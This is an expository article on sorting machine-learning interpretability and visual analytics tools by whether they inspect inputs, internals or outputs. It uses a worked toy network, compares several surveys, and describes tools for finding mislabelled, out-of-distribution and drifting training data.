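# Grouping machine-learning interpretability tools by whether they inspect inputs, internals or outputs

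## The data a model receives, computes and returns

Machine-learning interpretability is the study of how to find out what a machine-learning model does and why. Its tools range from charts of a model's mistakes to programs that search a neural network's internals for recognisable concepts. Many come from visual analytics, a field that builds interactive graphics for exploring data. In *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) reviewed 143 papers on such tools, all published between 2016 and 2022.

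Interpretability tools can be grouped by whether they examine the data a model receives (inputs), the numbers it computes from that data (internals) or the result it returns (outputs). The grouping is easy to remember. It also seems to suggest that tools that examine internals can find things that other tools miss, though this is not obviously true. Even sorting papers this way has been difficult, since Wang and colleagues tried it on their own papers and ended up with two groups instead of three. The harder question is whether knowing which data a tool inspects tells us what we can establish with it.

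### One example through a small network

A trained model is a calculation whose constants are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents for definitions of "model". They define a present-day neural network model as its trained parameters plus its architecture, which is the full specification of how the parameters turn an input into an output. Most of the parameters are weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the network's nodes, or "neurons".

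Network A is a model of this kind, small enough to work by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, neither of them negative. It has two hidden units (nodes between input and output) and one output, z:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
z  = h1 − h2
```

The six weights are the multipliers in these formulas. Both inputs enter h1 with weight 1. They enter h2 with weights 1 and −1, and the hidden units enter z with weights 1 and −1. The instruction max(0, …) replaces any negative number with zero. U Kang, in lecture notes from Seoul National University, gives this "rectified linear unit" as the default choice for hidden units. Without it, the two layers would reduce to one linear formula, and network A would return 2 × x2 for every input. Kang illustrates this limit with the "exclusive or" function, which no purely linear model can compute but a network with two hidden units can.

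When the input is the pair (3, 1), the first hidden unit adds the two numbers and gets 4. The second subtracts 1 from 3 and gets 2. The output is 4 − 2 = 2. Engineers call this run from input to output a forward pass. The input data is the pair (3, 1), and the output data is the number 2. The internals are the hidden values 4 and 2, which are the network's activations for this input, and the network's six weights.

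Large networks do the same thing, but with too many operations to inspect by eye. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar (2025) notes that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and that nobody can follow the exact path from input to prediction. People therefore want tools to help them interpret these networks.

### What changes with the input and what stays put

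The internals of network A include its weights, which are the same for every input, and its activations and gradients, which exist only for a particular input.

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when another value changes slightly. At (3, 1), a small increase in x1 raises h1 and h2 by the same amount. These increases cancel in the subtraction, so the gradient of z with respect to x1 is 0. A small increase in x2 raises h1 and lowers h2 by the same amount, so z rises twice as fast as x2 and the gradient is 2. At (1, 3), x1 − x2 is negative, so h2 stays at 0 when either input changes slightly. Only h1 changes, and both gradients are 1.

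| | Input (3, 1) | Input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Activations h1, h2 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Gradients of z with respect to x1, x2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Output z | 2 | 4 |

Tools can also take the gradient of an output with respect to an activation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for explaining models that read tissue slides and describes both uses of gradients. In pathology, the result is usually a heatmap of the image regions that most influence a prediction.

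Sun and colleagues' definition distinguishes weights, which are part of the model, from activations, which are intermediate results that do not persist after the computation ends. A person can store a network's weights as a file and study them without any input, but has to choose an input and run the network on it to get an activation. A tool that reads activations therefore always uses input data too, so the label "inspects internals" covers only part of what it does.

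### Training data and data met in use

"Input data" can include both features and annotations. Wang and colleagues write a dataset as a pair ⟨X, Y⟩, where X holds the features of each example, such as a person's age and income or the pixels of a picture, and Y holds any annotations, such as the correct class of each picture. The model receives X, and supervised training uses Y as the target for the model's output.

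Suppose a training example pairs the input (3, 1) with the annotation 2.4. Network A returns 2, which is too low by 0.4. Raising the weight from h1 to z from 1 to 1.1 would correct the error, since 1.1 × 4 − 2 = 2.4. Real training procedures make much smaller corrections to all the weights at once and repeat them over many examples. When training ends, the developers usually freeze the weights. The model then receives new inputs without annotations, in a phase called inference. It no longer uses the training examples, which remain in it only through their effect on the weights. For this reason, Sun and colleagues place training data within the scope of the model, but they treat a user's chatbot prompt as temporary runtime data.

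A tool that "inspects inputs" might check a training set for wrong labels or examine one case that the model has just handled. These tasks require different permissions, because users can always see the input they supplied but can seldom see the training data.

The data a model receives may differ from the data that people collected. Wang and colleagues mention a study of facial expressions that began with video. The researchers reduced each frame to 14 measurements, such as the vertical displacement of the chin, and gave the model only the resulting series of numbers. A display of that model's inputs would show the series and no faces. A chatbot's model, by contrast, receives more than the user typed, because its input also includes the operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and sometimes documents that other software has looked up.

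### The form of internals and the form of outputs

Neural networks such as Network A have activations and weights, but decision trees don't. A decision tree sorts each example by a series of yes-or-no questions, and its internals are the rules that determine those questions and their order.

scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure*, a worked example from the documentation of a popular programming library, trains such a tree on 112 iris flowers of three species. The finished tree asks at most two questions. If the petal is no more than 0.8 cm wide, the flower belongs to the first species. Otherwise the tree compares the length of the petal with 4.95 cm. One test flower has a petal 2.4 cm wide and 5.1 cm long, so it fails both conditions and ends at a leaf, the tree's term for an end point, where 97.4% of the training flowers belonged to the third species. The two thresholds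 play the part that weights play in network A, since they stay put whichever flower comes along. The path of the individual flower is the counterpart of the activations.

Despite this parallel, gradients are no use for the tree, because a slightly longer petal doesn't change the answer until its length crosses a threshold, where the answer jumps. A program written to read gradients therefore won't work on this tree. Nor will a program written to list split rules work on network A, which has none. As Wang and colleagues observe, the kind of model largely determines the format of the intermediate data.

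The format of a model's output depends on its task. A classifier returns a class and a clustering model returns a cluster number, whether the inputs are pictures or table rows and whether the model is a tree or a neural network. For example, a neural network that classifies iris flowers would return one of three species, just as a decision tree would.

How much of the output a user sees can limit what they learn about a model. Suppose the owner of network A reports only "high" when z exceeds 1 and "low" otherwise. The inputs (3, 1) and (3, 2) give z = 2 and z = 4, but the user gets "high" both times and can't tell that x2 affected z. Explanation methods for classifiers often need the continuous score, not just the final class, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel's (2021) survey of more than 70 earlier surveys.

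Some data is hard to classify as either output or internal. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they give an answer. These steps resemble internals because they come between the question and the answer, but they are text the model has produced, and a person can read them without access to weights or activations. It seems more natural to count them as output data, though a provider may choose not to show them.

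### Who may look, and what a tool needs

The interpretability literature often uses two pairs of terms, one for a person's permissions and the other for a tool's requirements.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use terms from software testing to describe how much access a person has to a model. A person with black-box access can design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to some activations or to the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. They class training data separately as "outside-the-box" information, along with source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

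Other papers define these terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing, includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, but typically not the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, also includes the training data. It uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that has the logs and prompts of a system it deployed but none of the model's internals. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "white-box access" alone whether an auditor had the training data. Casper and colleagues' usage fits a grouping by data best because it separates training data from internals.

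"Black-box access" is also easy to confuse with "black-box model", which many authors use to mean any model too complicated for people to understand. A developer who has all the weights of a large network has white-box access to it, even if it is a black-box model in this sense.

Interpretability tools are usually described as model-agnostic or model-specific. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) give the standard definitions in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, so it can be applied to any model. A model-specific method uses internal structure, such as the weights of a linear model or the cut-offs of a decision tree, so it works only on models with that structure. Innani and colleagues use almost the same wording five years later, with gradients and activations as their examples of internal structure. Schwalbe and Finzel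 use "black-box" as a synonym for model-agnostic and "white-box" as a synonym for model-specific.

Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, call a method agnostic if it can interpret any type of model and specific if it can interpret only one type. Their definitions do not mention access to the model's internals. This usually makes no difference, because a tool that reads internals depends on their format, but the distinction is unclear in some cases.

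A person with black-box access can use only model-agnostic methods, while white-box access also allows model-specific ones. Someone with white-box access may well still prefer a model-agnostic method in order to treat several different models alike. According to the auditing paper, perhaps the key benefit of black-box audits is that one standard procedure can be used on many systems.

Network A illustrates the difference between black-box and white-box access. A tester with black-box access starts from (3, 1), where the output is 2. Changing the input to (4, 1) leaves the output at 2, while changing it to (3, 2) raises it to 4. The tester concludes that x2 matters here and x1 does not. A second tester, with white-box access, reaches the same conclusion from the gradients, which are 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, but can also see that x1 feeds both hidden units and that its two effects cancel. This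 gives the second tester reason to suspect that x1 matters at other inputs, and it does. Changing the input from (1, 3) to (2, 3) raises the output from 4 to 5. The first tester could also have discovered this by trying those two inputs.

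## What surveys found when they sorted visual analytics tools

Wang and colleagues first labelled the papers in their survey by whether the tools dealt with inputs, internals or outputs. They soon dropped this scheme because almost every paper covered both inputs and outputs. Only the internals label distinguished between papers, which left two groups instead of three. This happened partly because of how the tools work and partly because of which papers the survey included.

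### Which papers they kept

Wang and colleagues searched six visualisation venues: the conferences IEEE VIS, EuroVis and PacificVis, and the journals *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics*, *Computer Graphics Forum* and *Computer Graphics & Applications*. They selected 591 candidate papers by title alone. After reading abstracts and introductions, they dropped 36 papers unrelated to machine learning, despite a word such as "learning" or "deep" in the title, and then 375 that used machine learning to make visualisations or analyse data but did little to explain a model. Finally, they dropped 37 papers that were conceptual or covered only a model's architecture or settings, which left 143.

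One of the 37 papers the survey excluded at the end presents Net2Vis, a program that draws a network's architecture for publication. It shows the model without any inputs or outputs. By requiring every paper to involve data, the survey therefore left out some work that would not have fitted the usual pattern. This may have made the pattern look a little more common than it was, but even if all 37 papers had been exceptions, they would still have been a minority.

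Of the 143 papers, 81 deal specifically with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The other 62 explain classic models, such as decision trees, or offer a method general enough for any model. This split doesn't separate model-specific tools from model-agnostic ones. Wang and colleagues describe their tool DeepVID, which explains image classifiers, as model-agnostic, yet it is among the 81. The 62 include both tools for one kind of classic model and tools for any model.

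### Three labels but only two groups

Three yes-or-no labels allow eight combinations, or seven if we leave out the one where every answer is no. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Inputs | Internals | Outputs | A tool that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A browser for finding duplicate photographs before training |
| No | Yes | No | A chart of a network's weights |
| No | No | Yes | A histogram of a classifier's scores |
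| Yes | Yes | No | A map of the activations that different photographs cause |
| No | Yes | Yes | A chart that sets changes in weights beside changes in scores |
| Yes | No | Yes | A list of cases with the model's prediction for each |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The same list with the activations for each case |

Almost all the papers belonged in the last two rows. Wang and colleagues don't say how many papers fell in each row, and they stopped after "some initial labeling". They saw little reason to continue because earlier surveys had already divided tools into model-specific and model-agnostic ones.

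It makes sense that the other five rows are nearly empty. A prediction means little without its input. If a screen shows that network A returned 2, the user will want to know that the input was (3, 1). Marking the prediction right or wrong also requires the correct answer, which is an annotation and so counts as input data. Activations depend on inputs too, and people who study them usually want to know how they affect the model's answer. Tools built mainly to show internals therefore tend to show inputs and outputs as well.

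A surveyor could still put each paper in a single category by asking which data its tool is mainly about, but the choice would often be difficult. ActiVis, for example, displays a network's activations for groups of examples, such as those of one class or those the network got wrong. The display shows internals, but the user chooses what to display by looking at inputs and outputs.

### Sorting by type of input, and by operation

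Wang and colleagues next tried a distinction from database research, between structured data and unstructured data such as images, text and graphs. Most of the data in the papers they surveyed was unstructured, so one group would have been far larger than the other. The split would also have put images and text in the same group, although they pose different problems for a model.

The surveys sorted input data into five types. Tabular data has a row for each example and a column for each feature. Sequential data, such as text or a series of weather readings, has an order. Arrays are grids of numbers, usually images. Graphs consist of items and the links between them, as in a social network. Multi-modal data combines several of these types, as video combines images with a sequence.

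One of their reasons for grouping by the form of the inputs was that inputs keep the character of the original data, and that developers have designed particular models for particular types of data. Grouping by the form of the internals or outputs would largely have meant grouping by model or by application, which earlier surveys had already done. Internals and outputs can also be more varied than inputs, so grouping by them would have required many subcategories with unclear boundaries.

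These reasons for arranging a survey this way don't imply that inputs are the most informative data to inspect. The five types describe the data the model receives, regardless of what the tool inspects. A tool that displays an image classifier's activations goes under arrays, as does a tool that helps people correct photograph labels. A researcher who works with graphs can use this arrangement to find tools for graphs, but not to tell which of them inspect internals.

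The division into inputs, internals and outputs did hold in another part of the survey, which classified what people do with the data. Wang and colleagues first tried grouping papers by chart type, but charts such as scatterplots appear in every kind of data analysis. They then collected the verbs from the passages where each paper lists what its tool must do, and merged similar ones into six tasks: present, explore, compare, assess, generate and improve data. The objects of those verbs were always inputs, internals or outputs.

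The three-way grouping seems to sort individual operations better than whole tools, because one tool can present inputs, internals and outputs. For example, a tool can lay out input images in a grid, colour a heatmap according to a network's hidden values, and draw a line through the probabilities of the different output classes. Readers would learn very little from one label for the whole tool, but they could tell what each part of the screen shows if each operation were labelled.

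Some operations need more than one kind of data. Suppose a loan model approves men and women at similar rates, and white and Black applicants at similar rates, but approves white men much more often than Black women. An analyst can find this disparity only by comparing outputs across combinations of input features. Wang and colleagues therefore describe bias analysis as a diagnosis of both inputs and outputs.

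### Researchers check outputs more often than inputs

Wang and colleagues counted how often each operation on each type of data appeared in papers. Under "assess", their table has 12 entries for input data quality and 87 for the performance shown by outputs. Half of the 12 concern arrays, and none concerns graphs or multi-modal data.

A paper that covers two types of data can appear twice in these counts, so the 87 entries for assessing performance may represent fewer than 87 papers. The entries for presenting individual examples add up to 144, one more than the number of papers in the survey. Double counting still can't explain the gap between 12 and 87, since even 12 papers would be a small share of 143.

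The gap is in checking whether the data is any good. Visualisation researchers did work on inputs in other ways. The same table has 27 entries for improving data, for example by correcting labels or choosing better features, and another 19 for generating data, which often means altering an input to see how the model responds.

People who build models do seem to want help finding problems with data quality. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022), in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 27 people with experience of machine learning to rate possible uses of visualisation from 1 to 5. Most gave the top score to showing problems with data quality, and most also gave it to comparing how different algorithms perform. The group was small and rated nearly every use highly, so the ratings don't show which use people want most. But they don't suggest that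 researchers built few tools for data quality because nobody wanted them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their coding involved judgement. Some papers, for instance, mainly compare models but briefly describe improving one, so their place under "improve" is debatable. The researchers published a spreadsheet with their reasons for coding each paper as they did, so that readers could propose different codes.

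### Eleven kinds of visualised object

A newer survey, *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026), uses finer categories. It covers 184 papers from the IEEE VIS conferences of 2016 to 2025. Six coders recorded 24 properties of each paper. As a check, two coders worked independently on each of 41 papers and agreed 94.21% of the time. This is an average over all 24 properties, so agreement on any one of them may be higher or lower.

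One of the properties is what the tool displays. The coders had eleven options for this, including "others", and the table arranges the ten named options by the three kinds of data.

| Kind of data | Objects in the coding scheme |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Input data, ground-truth labels, engineered features |
| Internals | Latent features, internal states |
| Outputs | Predicted labels, output results |
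| No clear place | Performance data, training progression, model architecture |

Some kinds of data are hard to sort into inputs, internals and outputs, even when coders classify single displays instead of whole tools. Performance data has no clear place because it comes from comparing outputs with labels. A chart of training progress may track a model's errors or its internal values over time. Architecture is part of the model, but it describes the calculation and isn't one of the numbers in it.

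Xing and colleagues don't report how many of the 184 papers show internal states. They present the distribution as a diagram and describe it as relatively balanced across the different objects, which suggests that displays of internals are neither rare nor dominant.

They do give numbers for the stage of work that the displayed data comes from. In 118 cases, people used visual analytics to steer a model's development, for example by changing its settings after seeing its mistakes. Of these 118 workflows, 95 displayed data from the evaluation of the model. Only 33 displayed data from data preparation, 27 from training and 25 from setting up the learning process. A workflow can count under several stages. (The paper describes the 118 as 80% of the systems surveyed, but 118 is 64% of 184. The share comes to 80% only with the papers that cover both development and later use.)

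This resembles the gap that Wang and colleagues found between output performance and input quality, but the two results are not independent, because both surveys cover IEEE VIS papers from 2016 to 2022 and must share many of them. The surveys also measure slightly different things. Evaluation data consists largely of predictions and performance scores, but Xing and colleagues also mention latent features and internal states that people inspect in these workflows, so it would be wrong to say that 95 workflows displayed only outputs.

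Xing and colleagues interpret the imbalance as too much attention to symptoms and too little to causes, since bad data causes many of the failures that evaluation reveals. Their own figures weaken this criticism. The most common action in the 118 workflows was adjusting hyperparameters, settings such as the speed of learning (39 workflows), followed by changing features (28), selecting examples (25) and editing data (20). The last three all alter what the model learns from, so it appears that people often look at a model's results and then fix its inputs. Grouping tools by the data they display would miss this, because people may inspect one thing and change another.

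The newer survey also covers tools that users control by typing instructions in ordinary language. Almost nobody did this before 2022, and the change came mostly after the period Wang and colleagues covered. Since then, many papers have dealt with large language models, whose users repeatedly revise a prompt and read the answer. According to Xing and colleagues, most of these tools offer a text box and a display of the output, with almost nothing to show how the prompt affected the model's internal representations. If so, recent work on language models in this field relies heavily on inputs and outputs, although the models have plenty of internals to study.

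### Other ways to sort the same tools

Other surveys have grouped much the same literature by stage of work, by purpose or by people's role. Shixia Liu co-wrote two of these surveys as well as the one with Wang. The groupings differ more because of what each survey is for than because of rival views of how the tools work.

*A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sorts 259 papers by when in a project people would use the technique, with 37 before model building, 78 during it and 144 after it. This helps developers find techniques for the next step of a project. The stages roughly match the kinds of data the techniques examine. Techniques used before building deal with data and features, and those used during building often show how a model works. Those used afterwards are for people who want to understand a model's results, so they usually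 leave out its internal workings.

The number of output tools in a survey depends heavily on what the surveyors count as a tool for machine learning. Most of the 144 papers in the "after" group help people explore the results of an analysis, such as how a phenomenon changes over time. Wang and colleagues would probably have excluded many of these, because they dropped papers that used machine learning to analyse data without explaining much about the model. Surveyors who include such papers will find far more tools for inspecting outputs, even if researchers are no more interested in explaining models through their outputs.

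**By purpose.** In *Towards better analysis of machine learning models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) distinguish understanding (finding out why a model behaves as it does), diagnosis (finding out why training went badly) and refinement (improving the model). This grouping suits someone who knows what they want to achieve but not which data to look at. Purpose and data can vary separately. For diagnosis, Liu and colleagues describe tools that show the distribution of a classifier's scores, which are outputs, and CNNVis, which shows the neurons of an image network and the connections between them. They also list CNNVis under understanding, so tools overlap in this grouping too.

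**By human role.** In *VIS4ML*, Sacha, Kraus and colleagues built an ontology (a formal map of concepts and their relations) to show where people could contribute to machine learning. They sort the steps of a project by whether human knowledge goes into them, comes out of them, both or neither. Updating a network's weights during training is usually automatic. Starting a training session requires a person's decision, and a prediction gives a person something to learn from. When someone explores data visually, knowledge flows both ways. This grouping could help a team decide which steps to automate, but it gives little information about which data a tool needs.

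Sacha and colleagues also coded 21 published workflows for six goals. Eight workflows examined input data, 16 examined the model itself, including its neurons and hidden states, and 16 analysed its results. They chose these papers as a starting point for their ontology, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. The workflows averaged more than three goals each, 70 in total, and two had all six. A typical tool in this literature does several things, and any scheme that assigns it to one group will leave some of them out.

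**By what people doubt.** Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, who ran the questionnaire, sorted 200 papers by the part of the process that a user might distrust: the raw data, the processed data, the learning method, the finished model or its evaluation, which includes the user's own expectations. They assigned any issue that concerns several of these levels to the earliest one, because problems early in the process affect everything after them. Each issue therefore has a single category, which doesn't show every level at which the issue arises. *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (2024) describes a later version of the collection, which had reached 542 techniques by the fall of 2023, still sorted with the original scheme of 119 categories.

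Whether a tool uses a model's internals is one of many properties by which it can be classified. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel call this property "portability" and list it beside others such as locality, which concerns whether a method explains a single prediction or the model as a whole. A model-agnostic tool could explain either.

### Whether the tools work

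The surveys cover what researchers built and which data they displayed. They don't measure whether the tools helped anyone understand a model better, because the coders read papers and did not test tools. A high count for output performance may mean that outputs are useful, or just that they are easy to get and draw. The counts also come largely from visualisation venues. Wang and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction and language processing, among others, because they couldn't search every venue thoroughly.

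Xing and colleagues write that their survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning, but this kind of evidence can't support so strong a claim. Their strongest relevant figure is that 60.3% of the papers report a concrete action that someone took with the tool, such as changing a setting or correcting a label. This shows that people could act on what they saw, but showing that the tools helped would also require knowing whether the models improved, and whether they would have improved as much without the tool. Papers about tools that achieved nothing are also less likely to be published, so a review of published papers tends to make the tools look better than they are.

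In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) compared the claims in recent papers on visualisation for machine learning with what the researchers had studied, and found potential gaps. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the pair examined 52 papers. They were concerned that researchers were not testing their tools under realistic conditions and were claiming wider applicability than the tests could support.

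This review gives a reason to be careful with the success stories that other surveys count, although it is also a review of papers and so doesn't show that the tools fail. A tool that helped one expert with one dataset may not help another expert with a different model, and coding the paper as a success doesn't show whether it will.

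## Tools that inspect training and test data

A dataset can have wrong labels, lack some kinds of example, go out of date, or contain features that appear together only by accident. By 2022, visualisation researchers had built tools to find each of these faults, mostly in images and with much smaller models than today's. Newer tools do similar work on the text that language models learn from. Nearly all of them use something besides the data, such as a model's predictions or features from a second network.

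### Wrong labels

Training labels gathered at low cost are often wrong. Clothing 1M is a collection of pictures from online shops, labeled by a program that used the sellers' descriptions. Up to 38.5% of its labels are reportedly wrong, and there are too many pictures to check by hand. *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data*, by Xiang, Ye and colleagues, presents DataDebugger, a tool in which an expert checks a few hundred examples and an algorithm uses them to correct the rest.

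DataDebugger first draws a map of the dataset. Each image is a dot coloured by its label, and similar images lie close together, so a brown dot among blue ones may be mislabelled. Because a map of every image would be too crowded, the first view shows a sample weighted towards images whose neighbours have different labels. The expert zooms in on suspicious areas, looks at the images, and confirms or corrects their labels. The checked images become "trusted items".

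The algorithm then spreads the corrections. It builds on the method in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018), which looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make a newly trained model predict the trusted items correctly. Suppose the expert confirms that a sleeveless padded garment is a down coat, but a model trained on the current labels would classify it as a vest. The algorithm looks for the "vest" labels that cause this mistake and changes as few of them as possible. The expert then examines the updated map, adds more trusted items where something looks wrong, and runs the algorithm again.

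Xiang and colleagues tested this on 37,497 of the clothing pictures, for which they also had correct labels. After four rounds and 306 trusted items, the share of labels that were right had risen from 61.73% to 75.02%. When a program chose the same number of pictures for the expert to check, without the map, the share reached 72.44%. The map therefore seems to account for about 2.6 points of the 13.3-point gain, and the checked labels and the algorithm for the rest. Only one expert took part, so the 2.6-point estimate is uncertain.

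Many of the automatic changes were mistakes. The researchers corrupted 10% of the labels in a test set of 10,000 handwritten digits. The algorithm changed 875 labels, only 573 of them correctly, though the share of correct labels still rose from 90% to 94.89%. In the clothing test, the algorithm wrongly relabeled a cluster of jackets as down coats because the expert had not yet checked any pictures in that part of the map. These figures describe only the labels, so they don't measure how much better a model would perform after training on them.

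### Examples unlike the training data

Correct labels don't help a model with kinds of examples that its training data lacks. *OoDAnalyzer* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that was trained on dark dogs and light-coloured cats, and then confidently mistook white dogs for cats and black cats for dogs. These errors puzzled the researchers for several weeks. Examples that the training data doesn't cover well are called "out-of-distribution" (OoD) samples.

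OoDAnalyzer gives every test image a score for how unusual it is. It describes the image in ten ways, six of them taken from neural networks, and feeds each description to three simple classifiers. It averages the class probabilities from all 30 classifiers. If the classifiers disagree or have low confidence, the average spreads over several classes and the image gets a high score. The tool also arranges the images in a grid, with similar ones side by side, so that an expert can compare a high-scoring image with the training images most like it. Heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the prediction. Once the expert has worked out what is missing from the training images, the team adds images of that kind and retrains the model.

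In one case study, an expert examined a classifier for five kinds of animal. Besides the problem with colour, he found that the classifier mistook cartoon cats and dogs for rabbits because of their large ears, huskies for wolves, and striped cats for tigers. The team added pictures to fill each gap in turn.

| Pictures added to the training data | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 79.56% |
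| 44 dark cats and 48 light dogs | 84.01% |
| 51 cartoons | 85.58% |
| 400 huskies | 88.23% |
| 400 tabby cats | 89.12% |

The first 92 pictures improved accuracy more than the last 800, so the choice of pictures seems to matter a lot. However, the expert found the gaps by looking at the test images, and the team appears to have measured the gains on the same images. They also didn't try adding 943 pictures at random, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing well.

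A high score doesn't identify the fault. When two eye doctors used the tool on retinal scans, some of the scans it flagged were ordinary. One doctor looked at the 16 most similar training scans and found that three had wrong labels, which had probably misled the model.

### Data that change over time

A model can also get worse after training because the world changes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*, mention a factory whose quality-control model began to reject good motherboards when a new batch had a different height. Their tool, DriftVis, measures how far new data has moved from the training data. It uses a quantity called energy distance:

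```
d = (2A − B − C) / 2A
```

A is the average distance between an old example and a new one. B and C are the average distances between two old examples and between two new ones, counting each example's zero distance from itself. Suppose a weather model was trained on days of 10 and 12 degrees, and the new days are 14 and 16 degrees. Then A is 4, while B and C are both 1, so d = (8 − 1 − 1) / 8 = 0.75. If the new days were also 10 and 12 degrees, all three averages would be 1 and d would be 0.

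On its own, this formula raises false alarms. A month of weather data differs a lot from a whole year of it, even if the model was trained on the same month from earlier years. DriftVis therefore sorts the data into clusters and compares new examples only with training examples in the same cluster. If a cluster has no training examples, DriftVis treats its drift as the maximum.

When the drift rises, an analyst uses a scatterplot to see where the new data falls, selects some of it, and trains an extra classifier to work alongside the old ones. Yang and colleagues tried this with a model that sorted 7,926 papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, by topic. They trained the first model on papers from 2000 to 2003. By 2015 deep learning had changed the field, and adding a classifier trained on newer papers raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.74. A similar update for papers from 2016 to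 2018 raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.73.

The amount of drift was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. Drift reached 0.15 in 2007, when the model's accuracy was still 0.73 and the update added only 0.02. In 2015 drift was slightly lower, at 0.14, but accuracy had fallen to 0.58. The distance measures how much the inputs have changed, but not whether the change affects anything the model relies on.

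DriftVis also misses changes in the correct labels. If a shop decides that sleeveless down coats now count as vests, the pictures and the energy distance stay the same. ConceptExplorer, another tool that Wang and colleagues describe, could detect this change because it checks for a rise in the model's error rate. But calculating an error rate requires correct labels for the new data, and these are often expensive. Yang and colleagues chose to compare inputs partly to avoid this cost.

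### Features that occur together

A model can learn the wrong pattern from a dataset even when all the labels are correct. If nearly everyone in the sunscreen pictures has light skin, a model might use skin colour to recognise sunscreen. *DendroMap* (Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that can help people notice such patterns. It repeatedly merges the most similar groups of images until the whole dataset forms one tree, then shows the branches as nested rectangles filled with pictures. A user can start with a few large groups and click through to smaller ones.

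Wang and colleagues report that the tool's developers noticed light skin in the sunscreen pictures, and that this misleads models about what sunscreen looks like. The original paper supports a weaker claim. In it, an invented data scientist, Priya, examines a group of pictures of people with objects such as violins and sunscreen. She notices that most of the people have lighter skin, makes a note to add more varied pictures, and plans to test models for this problem later. Nobody in the paper trains a model and checks whether it confuses skin colour with sunscreen.

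The main limit of inspecting data is that it doesn't show what a model learned. If most sunscreen pictures in a training set show people with lighter skin, a model could learn to associate sunscreen with lighter skin, but it may instead use a better clue, such as the shape of the bottle. Finding out requires testing the model, for instance on sunscreen pictures of people with darker skin.

### What the tools use besides the data

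A computer can't easily judge whether two photographs are similar by comparing pixels, so developers often run each image through a neural network and use the activations from one of its last layers as a description. DataDebugger takes 4,096 numbers per image from VGG-16, a network already trained to recognise everyday objects. Bertucci and colleagues used another image network, ResNet50, for their user study. Other tools rely on predictions. For example, *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018) describes a tool that uses a trained classifier to suggest which labels are wrong and lets the user retrain the classifier after each round of corrections.

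| Tool | Fault | What it uses besides inputs and labels |
|---|---|---|
| DataDebugger | Wrong labels | Features from a second network, and a classifier fitted to the labels |
| OoDAnalyzer | Missing kinds of example | Features from several networks, predictions and heatmaps |
| ConceptExplorer | Drift | A model's error rate |
| DriftVis | Drift | Nothing to detect drift, but accuracy to check the repair |
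| DendroMap | Misleading patterns | Features from a second network, and predictions if available |

Only the drift detector in DriftVis works from inputs alone. It can do so because temperatures and word counts are already numbers that a program can compare.

A second network can hide important differences in the data. If VGG-16 represents two kinds of medical scan almost identically, a map based on it will mix them together, and a person may overlook the difference. The second network also makes it harder to group tools by whether they inspect data. DataDebugger uses activations, but they come from the second network rather than the model people want to improve, so it can clean data for any kind of classifier.

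### Describing the training text of language models

No one can read a million documents, so many researchers now ask a language model to label or compare texts, which becomes expensive for large collections. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) offer a cheaper method. They feed each document to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and pass its activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a few active features that people may be able to name. This produces a list of the concepts in each document, drawn from more than 61,000 labelled features. The reader can be a different model from the one that wrote the text or will be trained on it.

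One method compares two datasets by counting how often each concept appears in each and looking at the largest differences. It revealed bigger differences than asking a language model did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. The method can also find concepts that appear together unexpectedly. To test this, researchers hid 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the combinations, while a language model found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

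Jiang and colleagues then searched the data used in the later training of Tulu-3, an open language model. They found that mathematics questions in a special format tended to appear with the phrase "I hope it is correct". Such questions also triggered the phrase in Tulu-3's answers, which showed that the model had learned the pattern. This is stronger evidence than the sunscreen example because it connects a pattern in the data to the behaviour of a trained model.

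### Tracing an answer to matching text

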